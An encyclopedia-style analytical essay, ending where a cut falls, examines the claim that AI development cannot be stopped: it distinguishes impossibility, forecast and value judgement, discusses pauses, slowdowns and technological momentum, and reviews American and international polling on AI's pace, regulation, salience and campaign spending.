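# The claim that AI development cannot be stopped: public opinion, competition and momentum

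## What it means to say that AI cannot be stopped

Many executives, officials and policy analysts hold that AI development cannot be stopped. Some of them want the technology to advance as fast as it can, while others think it is dangerous and hope to guide it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, is in the second group. He has asked governments and rival companies to help slow the field down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable".

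He supports this with three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build AI safely. All three are reasons to think that ending AI development is undesirable. He gives much less support for the claim that ending it is infeasible. Only the first reason bears on that claim, and only if authoritarian states would continue after everyone else had stopped.

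### Three meanings of the claim

A halt is an end to some kind of AI development with no date set for resuming it. Someone who says that AI cannot be stopped may mean that:

- a halt is impossible, because nobody has the means to bring one about;
- a halt is possible but will not happen, because those who have the means will not use them;
- a halt is not worth attempting, because it would cost more than it gained or has too little chance of success.

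The claim that AI cannot be stopped can mean that stopping it is impossible, that it will not happen, or that it is not worth attempting. Whether it is impossible depends on whether anyone could find the data centres, cut off the supply of chips and detect cheating. Someone who says it will not happen is predicting what people will choose. Whether it is worth attempting is a judgement, and two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it.

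Evidence for one meaning of the claim that AI cannot be stopped is often not evidence for another. US President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI, according to the news report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). That is good evidence that the US will not halt AI development while he is in office, but not that it could not, since a refusal is meaningful only if he could have agreed. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. This is also a forecast, and it includes an exception that a claim of strict impossibility would rule out.

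*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to a book that argues for a halt, points out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that the US regulates everything from new drugs to hair styling. Its examples count against the idea that no government can ever restrain a technology, but they do not show whether governments would choose to restrain AI. Most of them are also rules that govern how an activity is done rather than stop it.

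Views about whether restraint is worthwhile can also change while its feasibility stays the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By September 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His change of mind did not depend on whether a slowdown had become easier to arrange.

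If a halt is impossible, it will not happen, but the fact that it will not happen would not make it impossible, because people leave many things undone that they could easily do. A low chance of success also does not make an attempt pointless. Someone who puts the chance of a halt at one in twenty, and who thinks AI might kill a great many people, could still find the attempt worthwhile, and an attempt that failed to end development might at least slow it. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, complains that even people working on AI safety showed strikingly little interest in the option. One plausible reason is that people who assume it is impossible never consider whether it would be worth trying.

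Kriti Upadhyaya, a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, uses all three meanings in one short commentary, *AI: Why We Can’t Stop (but Must Steer)* (Upadhyaya, 2026). She first writes that AI development "cannot be stopped" because the economic, military and geopolitical incentives to continue are so strong. Strong incentives make a choice likely without removing the power to choose otherwise, so they support the claim that a halt will not happen, rather than that it cannot. Later she calls trying to stop AI "neither realistic nor desirable", which combines a forecast with a judgement. Her proposals are also hard to reconcile with the claim that a halt is impossible. She wants the US and India to agree on capability thresholds, require safety tests of systems that exceed them, and limit the use of AI in especially sensitive areas. Governments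 able to do that would already have some of the powers needed for a halt.

### The argument behind the claim

People who make the claim seldom set out the whole argument, but its parts recur. Put together, they run:

1. The public will not force a halt.
2. Competitors, whether companies or countries, will not stop.
3. The money already invested in AI, and people's growing dependence on it, resist a halt.
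4. Therefore AI development will continue.

Every premise is about what people will do, or what they would lose by doing otherwise. So even if all the premises are true, they show only that a halt will not happen. They do not show that a halt is impossible or settle whether it would be good.

Weak public demand for a halt does not by itself show that AI cannot be stopped. Governments often act without popular demand, particularly on security, and a company can stop for its own reasons. Investment in AI and dependence on it are not enough alone either. They increase the losses a halt would cause, but a government or electorate that wanted one badly enough could accept those losses. The two premises make a stronger argument together, because politicians have little reason to accept large losses for a halt that few people demand.

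The competition premise is harder to assess because it can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that rivals will not stop merely because one company or country does. In that case, no single developer can end AI development by quitting, but all the main developers might still stop together. The stronger reading is that at least one capable developer will continue whatever terms the others offer. If true, this is enough by itself to show that AI development cannot be stopped, whatever voters want and however much money is at stake. But it is so close to the conclusion that it needs its own defence. That defence usually relies on the other two premises (governments feel no public pressure to sign an agreement, and investors press them not to) and on doubts about verification, or checking that others are keeping to an agreement.

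The argument works by elimination, so it fails if anything outside the list could halt AI development. One candidate is the serious incident that Garekar allows for, which might change what voters, companies and governments want all at once. Another is a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips.

### Halts, pauses and slowdowns

The word "stop" covers several policies. A pause is temporary, unlike a halt, and comes with a date or a condition for resuming, such as a safety test that new models must pass. If nobody ever meets the condition, the pause becomes a halt in practice. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately lower pace. AI companies also call this "pacing", and Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they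 have.

A halt, pause or slowdown is unilateral when one company or country acts alone, and coordinated when several act together on agreed terms. It might cover all AI research or only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A ban on training new frontier models would not affect most software used for translation or for analyzing medical images.

For these reasons, AI may be impossible to halt but still possible to slow. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported for the news site Axios that in November 2026 Amodei disclosed a delay in training. Anthropic and its rivals kept developing AI, but Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had chosen to move more slowly than it could have. This does not show that the field as a whole slowed. If a rival used the time to catch up, the delay reduced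 Anthropic's lead and changed little else.

A halt also needs more cooperation than a slowdown does. One capable holdout is enough to defeat a worldwide halt, but it would only weaken a slowdown. If the holdout is well behind the leaders, it may hardly affect the pace of frontier development until it catches up. Evidence that somebody will always carry on is therefore strong evidence that a halt would fail, but rather weak evidence that a slowdown would.

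### Technological determinism and technological momentum

Many statements of the claim draw on technological determinism, an older view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. Thomas Hughes, an American historian who studied how electricity spread, argued against this view. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he found it in news reports about computers, in histories of the Industrial Revolution and among his engineering professors, who dismissed politics as irrelevant.

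Hughes's main counterexample to the idea that technology follows its own course compares London with Chicago early in the twentieth century. Several large power stations supplied Chicago through a single system. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read in the evening. Hughes found that the cause was legal rather than technical. British physics was excellent, and British engineers designed their stations well and bought equipment from Germany and the US as well as at home. But from 1882 Parliament had passed a series of acts that kept electrical supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties, because local authorities could not regulate systems that spread beyond their borders.

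American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with Hughes from the mid-1980s, recounts how apprehensive local councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years. This is evidence against technological determinism, but it supports advocates of a halt less than it may seem to. Britain still electrified, though its laws slowed the process and made the resulting system odd and expensive.

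Determinist language remains common, and not only among people who sell AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders, an advocate of stricter regulation of business, for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans. That description is at odds with how most scholars now understand technological change. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that treating AI development as a "force of nature" mainly benefits the companies that produce and distribute AI. That may well be so, but a belief that benefits these companies could still be true.

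Hughes thought that societies have only limited control over technology. He coined the term technological momentum for a technical system's growing resistance to change as money, jobs, skills and habits come to depend on it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a commentary on his book *Networks of Power*, describes this as an inertia that a large technology acquires after it is widely adopted, by which time engineers have specialized in it and factories, investors and institutions have grown up around it. Some of the resistance is psychological. People invest emotionally in careers as well as financially in factories, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website.

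In the American Heritage interview, Hughes gave the large American car as an example. Manufacturers had designed it for the cheap energy of the 1930s, and Americans kept driving it for decades after conditions had changed. Then energy prices rose sharply, and the small European car began to suit America too. Habit and investment had kept the old design in use, but a large enough shock weakened their influence.

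Determinism and momentum have different implications for stopping a technology. If determinism is right, a technology is as hard to stop in its first year as in its fiftieth, because its course never depended on anyone's decisions. Momentum, by contrast, starts near zero and grows as commitments accumulate, which makes the technology harder to stop. A technology can also lose momentum when investors withdraw, skills lose their value or something better comes along. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept from Simon Fraser University in Canada, says that technology "is not fate" although people are "clearly not free to make whatever they please".

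The premise about investment and dependence is a claim about momentum, which can be stronger or weaker. Its strength depends on things that can be found out, such as how much money is at stake, whose jobs depend on AI and how fast that dependence is growing. People who state the premise as though it were determinism treat AI development as impossible to stop, when momentum only makes it harder to stop.

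### Forecasts that can change what they forecast

If determinism were true, a forecast about AI would resemble the forecast of an eclipse, which happens on the predicted date no matter how many people hear about it. A forecast that a bank will fail can change the outcome. A bank lends out most of what its depositors put in, so it cannot repay them all at once. Depositors who hear that it is about to fail hurry to withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals will bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. The forecast can also prevent the failure if it prompts a central bank to step in with a loan.

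Rehak makes a related distinction between weather, which follows physical laws, and social life, where a projection from past data holds only if the future repeats the past. His example is crime-prediction software, which was based on the assumption that crimes could be forecast by location, much as earthquakes might be. In some cases, fewer than 1% of its predictions were accurate.

The forecast that nobody will halt AI is like a forecast that a bank will fail, because the people whose choices it predicts can hear it and respond. These people include voters, executives and governments, and they sometimes hear it from witnesses at Senate hearings. A voter who thinks a halt is hopeless has little reason to ask for one, and a government that expects its rivals to race has a reason to race too, so the belief can help make itself true. The forecast might also alarm people into trying to stop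 AI. If there were no means of stopping it, beliefs could not change the outcome, just as they cannot change whether an eclipse occurs. If AI development continues after years in which people heard that it must, the forecast was accurate, but that does not show that development would have continued had they believed otherwise.

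## What the public thinks about the pace of AI, and how it has changed

The first premise of the argument that AI cannot be stopped is that the public will not force a halt. That could be true because people are content with AI's development, or because they are unhappy about it but care more about other things when they vote. Polls about AI itself mainly show whether people are content. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it, but the polls suggest that most of them want a slowdown rather than a halt.

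### The latest American polls

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

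About 8 in 10 also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. A respondent can call every goal important without giving up any of them, so the ranking of the goals is more informative than the size of any one majority.

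AP-NORC used a panel whose members it had invited at random, so enthusiasts and opponents could not sign themselves up. It is possible to check how precise such a poll is. For a simple random sample, the margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, and with 2,140 people it comes to

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,140) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far results typically fall from the true figure by chance. About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. AP-NORC's published margin is larger, at 2.9 points. The usual reason for such a gap is weighting. Pollsters give extra weight to the answers of people from harder-to-reach groups, which makes the result depend more on fewer people. A margin of 2.9 points means the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. That still puts the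 share who think AI is developing too fast between about 61% and 67%, provided that the people who took part think like those who did not.

Other pollsters have found similar results. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it to be faster. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that a May poll by The Economist and YouGov put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 71%. Three organizations produced the 63%, 71% and 64% figures using different questions and panels, so the differences are not evidence that concern rose and fell over the year.

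People who say that AI is developing too fast may want laws, schools and employers to catch up, rather than want AI development to slow down. The poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) came closer to measuring support for a slowdown. CBS's summary was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it might take jobs, and overall pessimism outweighed optimism.

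The CBS finding supports the premise that the public will not force a halt to AI development, at least for now, since most people do not want one. It does not support the broader claim that the public would oppose any restraint, because a politician who proposed a slowdown would start with most of the public on their side.

A large majority of Americans also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Yet Pew Research Center found in February that 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. So many Americans want more regulation but doubt that the government can do it well. Pew also found that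 59% had little or no confidence that AI companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

### When opinion changed

To see whether opinion has changed, it helps to have one organization ask the same question repeatedly. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results, in percent:

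| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern rose by 14 points in that period, mostly because fewer people had mixed feelings. Pew worded the question the same way in both surveys, but its 2021 question had been different, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do.

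The total hardly moved over the next three years. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the differences between 50%, 51% and 52% could easily be due to chance. This stability is a little surprising, since AI became far more capable and far more widely used over those years. One possible explanation is that the question doesn't measure how strong people's concern is, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times.

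Opinion also changed considerably within age groups while the total stayed flat, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, with most of the increase in the last two years. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell at every survey over the same period, from 59% to 47%, leaving them less concerned than the under-30s. Concern rose slightly among those aged 30 to 49 and stayed close to 60% among those 65 and over.

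Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks Americans whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought it did more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Pew's and Gallup's totals are hard to reconcile for the years between 2023 and 2026, but both show that young people have become much more negative about AI since 2024.

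Answers to two other repeated questions suggest that worry has grown recently. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

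Whether Americans have recently turned against AI depends on the measure. The overall balance of opinion shifted from excitement toward concern in 2023 and has held since, while expectations of job losses and personal harm have worsened more recently. Pollsters have not tracked opinion on the pace of development itself over a long period, so it is unclear whether more people want a slowdown now than three years ago.

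### How much the wording matters

Polls about slowing AI go back to 2023, and their questions vary widely. Campaign groups commissioned some of the most widely quoted of these polls. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter control of AI, commissioned a July 2023 survey of 1,001 people, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked Americans about both slow development and a pause.

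News organizations have asked their own questions. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported on a Harris poll about how companies should develop AI, for which Harris questioned 2,123 adults in May 2025, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, described a national survey of registered voters that made competition with other countries part of the question. The results range from just under two-thirds to about four-fifths:

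| What the pollster asked about | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| The same, with "not sure" as a fourth answer | 63% too quickly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Slowing down AI development or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 |
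| Creating AI slowly and getting it right the first time, or quickly despite mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly | Axios Harris, May 2025 |
| A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid | Fox News, December 2025 |
| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | nearly three-quarters in favour | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
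| An immediate pause until safety is proven | just under two-thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |

The highest figures for slower development come from questions that force a choice between two descriptions. The Harris poll paired slow development with getting things right and fast development with mistakes, so respondents could prefer the slow option without having any view about AI. The AP-NORC question is a better guide to what people think of the present pace because it lets respondents say they are satisfied with it.

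The two Future of Life Institute results are easier to compare because they come from the same survey. Support was only about ten points lower for an immediate pause than for slow, regulated development, a smaller gap than one might expect for a much stronger policy. But the question described a pause "until safety is proven", and people who dislike the idea of stopping AI may still agree that nobody should build something unsafe. They may not have considered that such a pause could turn into a halt. The CBS poll found little appetite for stopping AI, which suggests that some of this support would disappear if people thought a pause might be permanent.

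Few polls have compared slowing AI with banning it outright. The 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, a nationally representative academic survey, asked Americans about both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used its data and found broad support for regulation. People who saw greater risks in AI or trusted the government more were more likely to favour restrictions, whether slowing development or banning some systems. Those who trusted AI companies and AI itself were less likely to. It seems that people see a slowdown and a ban as related issues, and that anything that made AI look more dangerous could raise support for both.

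If people who distrust the government are less willing to let it restrict AI, the low confidence in government that Pew measured in February would limit support for restrictions even as fear of AI grows.

The Fox News question comes closest to testing whether Americans would slow down even if China did not, which is the case that matters most for the competition premise. About 8 in 10 voters chose care over speed, even though the reason given for speed was staying ahead of countries like China. However, they were not told that care would mean losing the US lead. Voters could have assumed that the US would stay ahead anyway, or that China would have to be careful too. So the result shows that mentioning China does not by itself make most voters choose speed, but not that they would accept falling behind.

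Polls without campaign-group sponsors support the finding that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The AI Policy Institute's 72% in 2023 is close to the 71% that The Economist and YouGov found in 2026 with a different question, and not far above the figures from AP-NORC and Pew. This agreement matters because both campaign groups want tighter limits on AI companies, and a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which results to publicize. The result for an immediate pause has less independent support and deserves more caution.

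Poll results also depend on who is asked. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reached through web panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Likely voters are the people politicians care about most, but they are not a cross-section of adults, so their answers are not directly comparable with those in the AP-NORC or Pew surveys.

### Party, age and use of AI

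Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think that AI is developing too quickly, by 76% to 54% in the AP-NORC poll. The margin of error is larger for a subgroup than for the full sample, so the Republican figure may not be a majority. Annenberg found the same 22-point gap on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thinking that the government had done too little. On both questions, Republicans who wanted more restraint far outnumbered those who wanted less. Only 9% told Annenberg that there was too much regulation.

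When Pew first asked its question about concern and excitement over AI, Republicans were the more concerned party. Concern then fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, and by June 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

Part of the explanation may be who is president. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% between 2024 and February 2026, a period in which Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. If opinion about AI partly follows opinion about the president, a change of president could move it again. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

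The pattern by age depends heavily on the question. AP-NORC found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. In the Harris poll of May 2025, older people were more cautious, with 91% of Baby Boomers wanting companies to take their time, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of Millennials. These results need not conflict, because young adults became more worried in the year or so between the two polls, and the Harris question's warning about mistakes may appeal especially to older people.

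Polls also differ on whether younger or older Americans are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely to expect this, though most in both groups did. CBS suggested this might be because younger people know AI better. A month later, Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 63% of those 65 and over. The results may differ because Pew asked about the next 20 years, or because of how each organization selected its sample.

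The Annenberg survey appears to support the idea that people worry less about AI once they use it. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The frequent users were also much more hopeful about education.

But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the difference does not show that using AI reassures anyone. If using AI did reassure people, worry should have fallen as use spread, but it has not. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, while the share expecting AI to do them more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points. Young adults also fit the theory poorly, since they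 use chatbots a lot and their worry has grown the most.

More cautiously, using AI may make people see more good in it without making them want less control over it. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of frequent users still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of those who had not used it. That 8-point gap was much smaller than the 25-point gap in pessimism. Frequent users were also nearly as likely as non-users to oppose new data centres in their area (60% against 64%). If wider use of AI makes a halt less likely, this may be mainly because people come to depend on it, since use has not yet made them comfortable with how AI is governed.

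### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that the share was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the question. At the low end, it was 16% in South Korea. A coordinated slowdown would need the cooperation of some governments whose publics are much less worried about AI than Americans are.

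People who are less worried about AI, or even enthusiastic about it, can still want stronger rules for it. A KPMG study in early 2023 found that 71% of people across 17 major countries thought AI regulation was necessary. Axios reported this that year, along with a separate survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations around the use of AI. In June 2023, a telephone survey for the German federal government asked 1,506 people whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers in *Understanding support for AI regulation* and found that support depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate.

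Chinese public opinion is the most relevant to the argument about competition, but the evidence on it is poor. Pew's 25-country survey did not include China. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the US.

The gap is so large that some of it is probably real, but there are reasons to doubt the Chinese figure. Ipsos runs these surveys online and cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. People in China may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The survey is weak evidence of whether the Chinese public would object to a slowdown, because the question was about products and services. Someone who finds a translation app useful could still want the government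 to hold back the most powerful systems.

### Whether people have settled views

These answers may not mean much, because people often answer survey questions they have never thought about, and many say they know little about AI. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 34% of respondents said they knew "just some" about it and 19% said "hardly anything". If most respondents are forming their opinions on the spot, a majority for slowing AI could disappear once a campaign against slowing it began.

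One way to test whether people are making up their answers on the spot is to ask them the same question twice. If they are, the second answer will have little to do with the first. Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Their answers on whether AI's impact on the US would be positive or negative had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts it perfectly.

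That is well short of 1, so quite a few people changed their answers. But the figure was 0.66 even for how often people had used AI in the past month, which is a matter of behaviour rather than opinion. Views about AI's impact were therefore about as stable as reports of using it. The result on AI's impact probably overstates the stability of public opinion a little, because it covers only 1,089 people. Most of the others had presumably answered "not sure" at least once, and their views are the least settled.

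The totals were steady as well. The share who thought that the government had done too little went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI's impact to be negative went from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. That opinion was less stable than the others (a correlation of 0.55), but random answers would not all have shifted in one direction. More likely, people were reacting to something, perhaps local disputes about data centres, which became an issue in major races before the midterm elections.

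Pew gave respondents a "not sure" option when it asked about the pace of AI, and 16% chose it. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone picked one of the three substantive answers. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both surveys, at 63% and 64%, but the share content with the pace was 19% in the Pew survey and 27% in the AP-NORC poll. The surveys were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a firm opinion mostly choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. If so, pressing them to answer does not inflate the majority who think AI is moving too fast.

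When Annenberg's spring survey asked what impact AI would have in various areas, 10% of respondents were unsure about medical research and 30% were unsure about competition between the US and China. On that competition, 43% expected a negative impact and 5% a positive one. A negative impact could mean that the US would lose or that the rivalry would become more dangerous, so this result is hard to interpret. Given this uncertainty, arguments about China may be able to change more minds than arguments about jobs or privacy.

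Cremaschi and colleagues reviewed earlier research and reported that support for regulation tends to increase when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. Information about the costs of regulation might reduce support.

People have less developed opinions about what exactly the government should do. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, while 33% were not sure. The Future of Life Institute found that people wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how the most advanced AI develops, ahead of the companies that build it. Politicians therefore have considerable freedom in choosing how to restrain AI, but a majority that favors slowing it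 may not agree on any particular way of doing so.

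## Whether public opinion can slow AI development

People who believe AI development will not be halted disagree about what the public wants. Some argue that most people do not want AI development to end, so no elected government will end it. Others argue that most people want AI to develop more slowly, but that public opinion is too weak to affect what governments and companies do.

The polls support the first argument for now, but only as an argument against a halt, since most Americans do want a slowdown.

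The two arguments also undermine each other. If governments do what majorities want, a slowdown should be on its way. If they ignore majorities, a halt could happen without majority support. The arguments are compatible only if public opinion can keep a government from doing something unpopular but cannot make it do something popular. This view is more plausible than either argument alone, and some research supports it. But it also counts against the claim that AI cannot be stopped, because AI companies sometimes need the public's permission, and public opposition could then block them.

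### Whether majorities get their way

The best-known study of this question in the US is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared the influence of three groups: people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and powerful interest groups.

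Middle-income opinion predicted policy fairly well on its own, but its effect almost disappeared once Gilens and Page controlled for the positions of the affluent and interest groups. They measured each group's support on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much a policy's chance of adoption changed as that support went from its lowest value to its highest. The coefficients were 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

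Critics dispute that average citizens are so powerless. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulated data to argue that Gilens and Page's method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) pointed out that average citizens may often get what they want even if politicians listen only to the rich.

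Gilens and Page also found that policy changes favoured by a narrow majority happened only about 30% of the time, and changes favoured by 80% happened about 43% of the time. This result matters more for AI, and it does not depend on who has the influence. American government has many points at which a bill can be blocked, so people who want no change have an advantage. A compulsory slowdown of AI development would need a new law, so its opponents have that advantage.

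Going by these figures, a slowdown bill that two-thirds of the public supported might have a one-in-three chance of passing within four years. This estimate is very rough, because many of the 1,779 proposals were less drastic than slowing a major industry, and people who think AI is moving too fast may not back a bill to slow it. AI could also advance a great deal in four years.

Opinion responds to policy as well as influencing it. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Wlezien studied whether Americans thought that the government spent too little, too much or about the right amount on defence and social programmes. When spending rose, fewer people wanted more of it. He compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm enough. The model is

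R = P* − P,

where P* is how much of a policy people want, P is how much they have, and R is their demand for more. Suppose the public wants AI regulation at level 7 on a ten-point scale and has it at level 3, so that R is 4. A law that raises regulation to level 5 halves the demand for more, although nobody has changed their mind about how much regulation they want.

The Annenberg survey's question about whether the government had done too little to regulate AI resembles the questions Wlezien studied. If AI fits his model, the majority who answered "too little" would shrink after a moderate law passed, long before AI development came near a halt. Public pressure could then slow development and fade. AI might differ from defence spending, though, because the technology becomes more powerful while the law stays the same, which could keep raising the amount of regulation people want. The model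 also applies only if people notice what the government does, and many may not follow AI policy closely enough.

### How much AI matters to voters

A majority has more influence when its members care enough about an issue to vote on it. Salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote, is very low for AI by the usual measure. In its *Most Important Problem* poll, Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem. In September 2026, 1% named advances in computers and technology, the closest category to AI, while 26% named the government.

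Other pollsters asked about AI directly and got similar answers. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the November elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

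Exit polls seem to weaken the claim that AI development cannot be stopped. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. A poll that lets people name only one issue misses an issue that is everyone's third concern. The exit polls let voters call any number of issues a major factor, which made it easy to agree that data centres were one, so they probably overstate how many votes data centres changed. Reason adds that voters mainly fear data centres will raise electricity prices, so some of them may have told NBC that their top concern was the cost of living.

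Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about frontier AI, since a voter angry about an electricity bill may have no view on how fast companies should train new models. The pace of AI therefore probably matters less to voters than the exit polls suggest.

Voters can support restrictions on AI even when they give the issue low priority. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician who restricts AI seems to have little to fear or gain from voters, so donors, unions and party leaders can easily have more influence than voters.

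### Candidates and campaign money in 2026

In the November 2026 midterm congressional elections, super PACs funded by AI companies and their backers spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

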